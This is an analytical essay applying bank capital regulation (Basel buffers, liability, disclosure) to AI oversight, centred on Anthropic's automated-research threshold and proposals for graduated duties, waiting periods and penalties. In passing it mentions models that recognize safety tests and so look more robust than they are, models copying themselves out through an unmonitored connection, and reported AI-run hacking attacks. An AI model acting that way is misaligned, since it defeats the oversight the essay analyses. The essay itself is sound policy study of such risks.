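In Anthropic's threshold for automated research, doubling progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally made training 9 times as effective in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in the same time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The company's models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

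Anthropic's public report in August 2026 put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called an early-warning threshold.

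METR's separate assessment of the pace in October gave a wide range of estimates. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

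The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of it, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

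The same acceleration can also look much larger on another measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Computing power also contributes to progress and has not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's clarification in April that the limit applies to overall progress therefore makes a large difference.

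Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. With a gate at two, honest assessors could have disagreed about whether to approve the model or stop it. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the evidence would be just as uncertain.

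METR's two conclusions are compatible because a model can cross an early-warning threshold without being dangerous. A ban at that threshold would have stopped models that both METR and Anthropic considered low-risk, while a ban at a much higher level would have left Anthropic with no extra duties before reaching it. Anthropic's policy acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

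### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements that grow with the risk, for models that developers use internally. The scheme has three measurements. Effective compute at risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 8 × 10²⁵. If the developer confined it to a tenth as many systems, the score would fall to 8 × 10²⁴. A completely isolated model would score zero, but a developer can quickly connect it to other systems, so Mehta adds a minimum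 reach for highly capable models.

The second measurement is testing hours, weighted by each evaluator's independence and access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. A fully independent team that spent 500 hours on the public interface would be credited with 500 × 1 × 0.2 = 100 hours. The developer's own staff, with full access and an independence weight of 0.5, would need 200 hours to get the same credit. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, and would also discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

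The third, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long tasks.

Under Mehta's scheme, a model with high compute at risk, few testing hours or low robustness would face tighter controls, such as isolated networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and more frequent audits. This gives developers more reason to test than a gate that blocks a model only when tests find a danger, because a developer facing such a gate may benefit from not testing.

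One weakness of the formula, however, is that it measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. A competitor could halve a model's score by deploying its own model twice as widely. The first model would be as dangerous as before, although Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. The EU's exemption for models that fall behind the frontier has the same weakness.

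Mehta would also tighten everyone's requirements when the whole industry speeds up, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. The main signal would be growth in compute at risk. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so a plain count of operations would have missed that acceleration. If "effective" compute includes better algorithms, the signal would register it, but someone would have to estimate how much the algorithms had improved and would face the same difficulties METR did. Mehta's supplementary signals, such as the rate of improvement on standard tests, are more promising here.

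Developers could manipulate all three measurements. Mehta's main remedy is a standard table for assigning autonomy and reach, which would limit a developer's own estimate much as the output floor limits a bank's. The table doesn't cover robustness, which is measured with a fixed set of tests, and a model that recognizes those tests may look more robust than it is.

Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with Basel. Capability is not on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts to check it against. AI changes within weeks or quarters, while a credit cycle takes years, and no central bank can rescue the system if the buffers fail. Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers might only look rigorous and so give false assurance, and replies that pilot exercises should test and correct the measurements. The pilots are worth running, but until they are complete, a regulator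 should use the scores only to add duties.

### Capital against misalignment

Regulators could apply the Basel idea more literally by making developers hold capital against misalignment. A riskier model would require a larger reserve, which would lower the company's return on equity and give investors a reason to want safer models.

If a developer had to hold a $10 billion reserve in equity, and equity cost it 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the reserve would cost it an extra $1 billion a year. A lower risk category that halved the reserve would save $500 million a year, so the developer would gain from reaching it by spending anything less than that each year on making its model safer. It might also reach the lower category by spending far less on a more favourable assessment, as some banks seem to have done.

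Setting the capital charge would be hard without anything like a default rate to start from. Revenue is a convenient base, but a model used internally, like Anthropic's Model 2, earns none directly.

The reserve could compensate the victims of smaller failures, such as a break-in by a company's AI agents. This matters because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. The reserve would do little after a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so for the worst risks it would work as a tax on estimated danger. The estimate would be the part of this scheme that a regulator could trust least.

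### The waiting period

A delay could also serve as the counterpart to a capital charge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation. Under this proposal, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The limits are meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow.

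Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. The company also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this had freed staff for security work and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If he is right, the delay led to security fixes that a payment into a reserve would not have produced.

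Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. If control were lost after six more generations of models, the waits would add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström's calculation generously assumes that progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers can go on working with the previous model, so the time lost is

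delay = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s),

where s is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model doubles the pace, a 14-day wait delays progress by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If it adds a quarter, the delays are about 3 and 18 days. Over six generations, even the 90-day version would gain at most nine months on the more favourable assumption.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If evaluators use the time, the waiting period can be useful even to someone who rejects both positions. METR's first two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports took ten weeks and three weeks, so neither would have fitted into 14 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for the three-week review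 and possibly for the ten-week one.

The waiting period still contains a gate, because someone has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. If a model's true improvement is just over the threshold but is measured as just under it, the wait falls from 60 days to none. A regulator could reduce the effect of such errors by making the wait proportional to the improvement. At 10 days per point on a standard index, measuring a 6-point improvement as 5.5 would shorten the wait from 60 days to 55.

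It would also have to define which work is forbidden. Anthropic's promise covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the new model may presumably still work on safety or security. But some tasks, such as repairing the software that runs experiments, serve both purposes.

### Graduated duties with a hard stop

Bank regulation already combines the two forms. Basel III adds a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 4.5 percent minimum for best-quality capital. As a bank uses up the buffer, it must retain 40, 60, 80 and finally 100 percent of its earnings, leaving less for dividends and bonuses. This puts the bank under pressure to rebuild its capital before it reaches the minimum.

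An AI regulator could do something similar with testing time. Suppose a developer must allow two days of outside testing for each point its model scores above 40 on a test of dangerous capability. If the model scores 80 or above, the developer may not release it until the regulator accepts its safeguards. Suppose also that the model's true score is 82, but the test result is 78.

| Design | What the developer must do at 78 | What it should have had to do at 82 |
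|---|---|---|
| Gate only | Nothing | Hold the model back |
| Graduated testing only | Allow 76 days of testing | Allow 84 days of testing |
| Both | Allow 76 days of testing | Hold the model back |

The gate alone would release the misread model immediately. Even a correct reading would have delayed it by only another eight days under graduated testing alone. The combined design allows the same initial mistake as the gate, but gives outside testers 76 days to discover it. Its drawback is that developers of less dangerous models also have to wait, and can shorten the wait by two days for every point they take off a score. Developers still have a reason to understate a score at 80, though a weaker one than with the gate alone.

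Mehta's scheme has a similar structure. Past measurements determine the ordinary controls, and a test result above a threshold announced in advance can tighten them immediately. Amodei's waiting period is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a company's records to see who used a model and when. But it is less sensitive to risk, because every model that counts as significantly more capable gets the same initial wait.

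This leaves open what should serve as capital in AI regulation. Capital is useful to a bank regulator because accountants can measure it, a bank can hold a little more or less of it, holding it costs the bank something, and it absorbs losses when the risk estimate was wrong. For AI, money can absorb losses only from harms that someone can compensate. Waiting time and testing hours are measurable and costly, and they provide a chance to find an error in the risk estimate before release, but they don't absorb losses.

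The closest equivalent to a capital charge is probably a limit on exposure, which Mehta's formula includes as reach. A developer uncertain about a model could give it to fewer people, run fewer copies, or keep it away from sensitive systems. An auditor can verify these limits from records, and the developer can relax them step by step as evidence accumulates. The developer loses sales or research time, but the model can do less damage if the assessment is wrong. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic did something similar when it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

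Exposure limits work best for harm that grows with use. If 100 agents have access to a company's files instead of 10,000, there will probably be fewer accidents. But thieves need to steal a model only once, and a model that copies itself to outside computers may need only one unmonitored connection. Publishing a model's weights removes the limits. For these dangers a regulator still needs a hard stop, set far enough below the level of risk it considers unacceptable to allow for error in the tests. If it wants a model at the unacceptable level to pass only 5 percent of the time, it must set the stop 1.6 standard errors below that level. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a developer would then need a model about 3.3 standard errors below the unacceptable level. More precise tests would shrink this margin, which would benefit the developer as well as the public.

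## Who bears the loss when an assessment is wrong

Capital also affects how carefully a bank measures its risks. Shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so they have some reason to want accurate estimates. That reason weakens once the possible loss exceeds what they have invested.

### Losses beyond the owners' stake

The bank in the first example had $8 million of equity and $92 million of other people's money. Suppose it can make a set of loans that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $14 million. On average the loans lose $2 million, so nobody should make them. But the shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than their $8 million. On average they gain $1 million (half of $10 million minus half of $8 million), while the bank's lenders lose $3 million. With $14 million of equity, the shareholders would bear the whole loss, so they would turn the loans down.

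Lenders who expected to lose money because a bank had understated its risk would charge it more or take their money elsewhere. Deposit insurance removes most of depositors' reason to do so, because the insurer repays them if the bank fails. Bondholders of a very large bank may also expect the government to rescue it. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) notes that such protection may lead banks to prefer borrowed money to capital. Charging riskier banks more for deposit insurance is a possible remedy, but *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) points out that the few countries that do this base the premium on risk-weighted assets, so a bank that understates its risk also gets cheaper insurance. In Germany, Behn and colleagues found more understatement at banks that had more to gain from it.

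### An AI developer's share of a catastrophe

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

expected loss to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected loss to the owners = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million at most

The owners bear at most a tenth of the expected harm, and less if a court might not hold the company responsible. A safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the chance of disaster would save society $500 million in expected harm but the owners only $50 million, so owners who cared only about money would not buy it. They would also spend too little on finding out whether the true chance was 0.1 or 1 percent, since the answer matters ten times as much to society as to them.

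If the harm were $10 trillion, the owners' figure would still be $100 million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also argues that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. The public bears the remaining loss, as the deposit insurer does for banks, but collects no premium.

A developer's staff could lose more than money. A catastrophe that killed most people would probably kill them and their families too, whereas bankers usually survive a bank failure. This gives staff a reason to be cautious, but only about disasters that would reach them. An attack that killed a million people on another continent might not reach them.

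Competition further weakens a developer's reason to stop. Suppose five developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, for a total of 0.5 percent. A developer that stops alone gives up its profits, but its employees' families still face a 0.4 percent chance, or more if its customers and researchers move to less careful companies. All five might prefer that everyone stop, yet each could decide to continue. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause. A developer that considers itself the most careful of the five may conclude that the world is safer if it continues, and outsiders can't easily check that belief.

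The courts could do little about such a race. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that if a company's progress leads its competitors to move faster and take less care, holding that company liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

### When an honest report pays

A regulator can try to supply the missing incentive by penalizing false reports. A firm that cares only about money will report honestly if

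chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

If a false report is worth $100 million and the regulator detects one in ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion.

After a heavy loss, a regulator often can't tell whether the bank lied or was unlucky. In Sizova's model the regulator doesn't need to know, because it charges the largest penalties to failed banks that had reported the lowest risk. Suppose a safe bank has a heavy loss one year in 20 and a risky bank one year in 10, and reporting low risk saves either of them $6 million a year. The regulator charges $80 million whenever a bank that reported low risk has a heavy loss. The risky bank would expect to pay $8 million a year to save $6 million, so it admits that it is risky. The safe bank would expect to pay only $4 million a year, so it reports low risk. Any penalty between $60 million and $120 million would lead both banks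 to report truthfully.

Supervisors can also use audits to detect understated risk. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) finds that they should audit banks that report low risk more intensively than those that report high risk, because a risky bank can hold less capital by claiming to be safe. Regulators should likewise audit AI developers more intensively when they report low risk.

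In 1995 the Federal Reserve sought comment on a "pre-commitment" approach, under which a bank would choose how much capital to hold against trading losses and pay a fine if its losses exceeded that amount. *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (Prescott, 1997) found the proposed fines inefficient and concluded that they might have to be high. An AI developer could similarly commit to a maximum number of unsanctioned actions by its agents in a year and pay a fine for any above it. This could work for frequent, minor incidents if outsiders counted them.

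All these penalties work only if the firm can still pay. Colliard shows how they can fail when two risk models disagree only about extreme losses. Suppose the models agree about loan losses of up to 6 percent, and a bank that reports the more optimistic model needs capital of only 4 percent. Losses of 5 percent would bankrupt the bank without showing which model was right. Losses of 8 percent would suggest that the bank had chosen the wrong model, but by then it would have no money to pay a fine.

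Colliard considers three solutions. The regulator can require enough capital for the bank to survive losses that reveal a false report, although this is wasteful if most banks reporting low risk are safe. It can reward banks that report high risk. Or it can promise to rescue only those failed banks that had reported high risk, although this promise might conflict with its other aims.

This problem is extreme for AI developers. An optimistic and a pessimistic assessment of the same model may both predict an uneventful year and differ only on the chance of a catastrophe whose damages the developer could not pay. No realistic amount of capital would cover those damages, but rewarding developers for reporting bad news might help. When Anthropic raised two of its own risk ratings in August 2026, a regulator could have given it more time to fix the problems instead of fining it for the earlier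 ratings. The reward should be smaller than the benefit of preventing the problem, or developers would have a reason to create faults to report.

A regulator can also reduce the gain from a false report. In Colliard (2019), supervisors audit banks' models and make capital requirements less sensitive to the models' results, which reduces the cost of auditing. For AI, this suggests that a good rating should exempt a developer from only a few duties. Colliard also finds that a national supervisor may tolerate biased models if its preferred capital ratios differ from those set by international authorities. A government that wants its own AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones could be tempted to tolerate biased self-assessments.

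Penalties for bad trading models have been small. Using the same 17 banks as the earlier study of trading models, Sizova estimated that the extra capital required after too many breaches averaged at least $11 million a quarter. When banks switched to looser models, their required capital fell by an average of more than $125 million. Because these are amounts of capital rather than fines, their yearly value to a bank is much smaller. If equity costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra capital would cost about $1.1 million a year and the looser models would save about $12.5 million. The comparison is rough because the estimate for looser models comes from fewer banks and later years.

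The banks' behaviour is consistent with weak penalties. One more breach in the past year made a bank about 4 percentage points less likely to switch to a stricter model, although it should have made a switch more likely. Breaches after a penalty were less of a problem where supervisors had more hours of training, so better supervision may partly make up for small penalties.

### Fines under the state AI laws

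The three American state laws on frontier AI set nearly the same fines. The table draws on AGORA's copy of California's law, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), and two law firms' summaries of the Illinois law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
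|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a false rating lets a developer avoid a delay that would have cost it $100 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the false rating even if the state caught every false statement, because the developer would pay only 1 percent of what it gained. If the state caught one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000. The fines apply to each violation, so a prosecutor could try to prove several, but it would take more than 100 in California, or 35 in New York, to exceed the gain. A developer found to have lied about catastrophic risk could also lose customers and investors, and perhaps lose far more that way than from the fine.

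Proving a violation would be difficult. California and Illinois exempt statements made in good faith, though California also requires them to be reasonable. Some exemption is necessary, because developers would publish as little as possible if every honest mistake led to a fine. But it's hard to prove that a rating of "low" was unreasonable when nobody has defined the term. The Illinois audits will help only a little. According to DLA Piper, they will cover a developer's compliance with its own framework, and the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted reports.

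Earlier versions of these laws had higher fines. An analysis by the California Legislature records that the maximum in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, Morrison Foerster reports. Even $30 million would have been too little in the example. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, set maximum penalties of 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, these would have been $100 million and $300 million. The larger penalty would have outweighed a $100 million gain if the state detected more than a third of false reports.

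A regulator that can suspend a model can already impose a larger penalty. If a model earns $10 million a day, an 11-day suspension costs the developer more than the $100 million it gained.

### Remedies for losses larger than the firm

Other remedies try to make someone pay or speak up when a developer's own losses are too small to make it careful. They differ most in what happens if the harm exceeds the developer's value or destroys the legal system that would collect the money.

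| Remedy | Harm exceeds the firm's value | Harm ends the legal system |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Works only up to the firm's value | Fails |
| Compulsory insurance | Works up to the policy limit | Fails, because the insurer would never pay |
| Punitive damages for near-misses | Works if there are enough near-misses | Works on the same condition |
| Deferred pay | Works weakly, if someone outside the firm holds the money | Fails, unless someone finds the false report first |
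| Personal responsibility | Works, since the firm's bankruptcy does not protect the person | Fails, unless someone finds the false report first |
| Whistleblower protection | Works if the warning leads to action in time | Works on the same condition |

Weil proposes the first three together in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and was still arguing for them in a February 2026 talk at Harvard College. Under current American law, someone harmed by an AI system must generally prove that the company was negligent. To do so, they must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and deciding not to build the system does not count. Strict liability removes this requirement, and already applies to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Courts or legislatures could extend it to advanced AI. In the $1 trillion example, strict liability would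 bring the owners' expected loss close to the full $100 million, but could not raise it further.

Compulsory insurance would add a second party that loses money when the developer is wrong, so the insurer would have its own reason to check the developer's self-assessment. Weil would make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy could not train or release the model. If the developer had to buy $50 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be $50 million, and it should charge at least that much. But because its payout would be capped at $50 billion, the insurer would have no more reason to worry about $1 trillion of harm than about $150 billion, and no financial reason to charge for human extinction.

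Courts could address these larger risks by adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation when an AI system causes a smaller harm that was a warning of a larger one. The developer would then pay before the catastrophe. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the example, the owners would not bear $900 million of the expected harm. If the same weakness has a 2 percent chance of causing a near-miss that victims can sue over, punitive damages of $45 billion would add the missing $900 million to the developer's expected payments (0.02 × $45 billion). If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the damages would have to be $180 billion, more than the company is worth.

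Weil accepts that the scheme works badly when such warnings are rare. It could also lead developers to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the large one. Legislatures would probably have to act, because punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and courts have never based them on harm that did not happen.

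A court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which developers and evaluators can't agree on. And many near-misses, such as Mythos 5's failed attack on a public software project, leave nobody with a claim for damages.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's case is strong for harms that a company can pay for, because liability makes the company pay without a regulator having to know the best safeguard. For catastrophes, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, because strict liability can't recover more than the company is worth, and punitive damages depend on near-misses that may never happen.

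Deferred pay and personal responsibility affect the people who make the decision, while the fines in the three state AI laws fall on the company. Sizova writes that a bank supervisor's powers may include making a bank cut or suspend bonuses and removing its directors and managers. If a developer's executive had to wait five years for a $20 million bonus, a 0.1 percent chance of losing it because of a catastrophe would reduce its expected value by only $20,000. A 30 percent chance of losing it because an inspector exposed a false assessment would reduce it by $6 million. Deferral can therefore discourage lying that someone is likely to discover, but it does little to make an executive fear a rare disaster. It would also have little effect on a founder with billions of dollars in company shares.

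Regulators could also require a named executive to sign each assessment, and could ban anyone who knowingly signs a false one from the industry. This would give the executive a reason to question staff before signing, though it would also encourage vague wording. The rule would work better for specific statements, such as "the filters cover all traffic", than for a risk rating of "low".

Whistleblower protection raises the chance of detection. If the chance rises from 5 to 30 percent, the penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain falls from $2 billion to about $333 million. That is still far above the fines in state law, so whistleblower protection can't replace larger penalties.

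California bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must usually tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

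These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer in another department notices a danger, only the state's general whistleblower law applies, and it protects reports of legal violations. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. Contractors at Anthropic might have been the first to notice that the biological-weapons filters did not cover their conversations.

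## Publishing risk assessments

Penalties deter a false assessment only if someone discovers that it is false. Auditors and whistleblowers can look for errors, and so can anyone else who can read the assessment. Pillar 3 of the Basel framework applies this idea to banks, relying mainly on investors to check their disclosures.

### Market discipline among banks

Under Pillar 3, banks publish tables whose layout the Basel Committee has largely fixed. The *Pillar 3 Basel III Public Disclosure Guide*, an unofficial handbook, describes several of them. KM1 lists a bank's main capital and liquidity ratios, OV1 breaks down its risk-weighted assets by type of risk, and CR1 separates defaulted loans from the rest. Banks that use internal models also publish their estimated default probabilities beside the defaults that followed. According to the BIS, the tables should help people compare banks within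 and across countries. Investors can then charge riskier banks more for funding, which an article from the Bank of England calls market discipline.

Suppose a bank with $46 million of bonds understates its risk and so needs $2 million less capital. If equity costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the bank saves $200,000 a year. If bondholders notice and demand an extra half percentage point of interest, the bank pays $230,000 more a year, which is more than it saves. But it pays the higher rate only on new bonds. If a fifth of the old ones come due and are replaced each year, the extra cost in the first year is $46,000.

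Probably few investors read the tables closely. *The updating of Pillar 3 disclosure requirements*, by the lobby group UK Finance, argues that very detailed tables might interest only a small number of analysts, rating agencies and sophisticated investors, and that rating agencies get the data directly from banks anyway. UK Finance's members would like shorter reports, but the point is plausible. A few expert readers may be enough if their trades move prices. The format described in the Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* would make their work easier.

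There is better evidence that investors react to bank risk in general. In *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, Flannery and Sorescu (1996) studied American bank bonds from 1983 to 1991. Investors distinguished clearly between safe and risky banks only toward the end of the period, when they had less reason to expect a government rescue.

In 2009, American supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups against the same hypothetical recession and published any shortfall in each group's capital. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that share prices reacted to the size of the shortfall. Because supervisors calculated these figures, using the same scenario for every bank, the finding is weak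 evidence for the value of banks' own reports.

Pillar 3 was too new to have much effect on the 2008 crisis. Many European banks published their first full reports only for that year, and American banks started later. More disclosure of the same kind might not have helped. Five days before it went bankrupt, Lehman Brothers reported a Tier 1 capital ratio of 11 percent, well above the international minimum of 4 percent. A published ratio is no more accurate than the risk estimates and accounts behind it, and creditors who expect a rescue have little reason to question it. The Basel Committee later concluded that the disclosure rules had failed to help investors identify banks' main risks early. It introduced more uniform tables in 2015 and extended them in its *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2017).

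### Who reacts to an AI risk report

Many more groups have an interest in an AI developer's risk assessment than in a bank's, but most have not visibly reacted to one.

| Reader | Possible response | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Sell shares or charge more for funding | Reactions to calls for a slowdown, but no clear reaction to a risk report |
| Business customers | Change developers or keep a model away from sensitive systems | No well-known case |
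| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | No well-known case |
| Employees | Object, resign or report a violation | Resignations and an open letter, though not clearly because of a published assessment |
| Researchers | Find errors and test claims | Frequent |
| Rival developers | Copy safeguards or research methods | Their staff read one another's reports, according to Cotra |
| Governments | Ask questions, investigate or restrict a model | Occasional |

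Business customers could hurt a developer most by leaving, but leaving would hardly protect them from a catastrophe. A hospital that switched from Claude to a competitor's model would be just as exposed to a pandemic that Claude had helped someone cause. Customers have more reason to react to ordinary failures, such as leaked records.

Employees often know about a danger before a report appears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). In July, after an AI-run hacking attack during a failed test, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for an international way to slow development, according to the German article *1.000 Mitarbeiter von OpenAI, Anthropic und Google schlagen Alarm* (2026).

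Researchers are the most active readers of published risk assessments. A blogger noticed that Anthropic had reported a total misalignment risk lower than one of its parts. After METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic in November, many forecasters expected faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But researchers can't raise a developer's costs the way bondholders can raise a bank's, so they have to persuade someone who can.

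Publication can at least prompt official questions, as when Congressman Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about a break-in the company had itself disclosed. But the June order against Fable 5 followed a private discovery by Amazon's researchers.

### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in what Huamani calls the biggest public stock offering ever. The company was worth $1.75 trillion when trading closed that day. Shareholders can now react to each risk report within minutes, but may not react in the direction a regulator would like.

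A simple formula for valuing shares shows why:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth + yearly chance of losing everything)

Suppose a developer expects a profit of $10 billion, and investors require a return of 10 percent and expect profits to grow by 6 percent a year. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company, its shares are worth $244 billion. If a risk report shows that the chance is twice as high, the value falls to $238 billion. But if the report also shows that AI is speeding up the company's research, investors might expect growth of 6.5 percent, and the value would rise to $270 billion despite the greater danger. Bondholders would worry more about the danger because they do not share in the extra profit.

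The market's response to the September call for a slowdown fits this reasoning. The Nasdaq fell 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Nvidia lost more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Investors seem to have cared about which companies would sell fewer chips and which would spend less on them.

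Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The shares still rose from the offer price of $83 to around $97 on the first day. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to new bad news, because Anthropic had given such warnings for years.

Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A report of faster automated research could therefore reassure shareholders while alarming a regulator.

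Shareholders who did want more caution would have little power to demand it, because a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company. The same shares protect the founders from shareholders who want more speed. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so it did not urgently need new funding. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more funding, which would give future investors some influence.

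Listing on a stock exchange does bring stronger legal duties. Investors can sue over a materially false prospectus, and the damages could far exceed the $1 million fines in state AI laws. In the filing, Anthropic said it might imminently meet its threshold for automated research, whereas in its public report in August it had estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. Two more months of progress may explain the difference, but fear of lawsuits would also encourage the more cautious wording.

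However, securities law mainly protects investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing devotes little space to the risks everyone else faces, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

### A standard template for AI risk

Anthropic's company-wide risk reports are hard to compare with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's findings about single models. A regulator could require a short table for each threat, with the full report attached.

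The right-hand column below shows how the table might have looked for automated research in August 2026. It uses facts that became public later, including some from the private version of Anthropic's report.

| Field | What the developer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A precisely defined event or level | AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress |
| Estimate | A number, even if a verbal rating accompanies it | Slightly below 2 times |
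| Confidence | The plausible range and the main reasons for doubt | Above 2 is plausible |
| Evidence | Tests, sample sizes, and who ran them | Model 2 solved 62.8 percent of CoBench; another indicator implied 1.97 times |
| Changes since the last report | New ratings, thresholds, models and safeguards | Threshold reworded in April; concrete tests no longer detect gains |
| Earlier forecasts | Each forecast beside what happened | None in comparable form |
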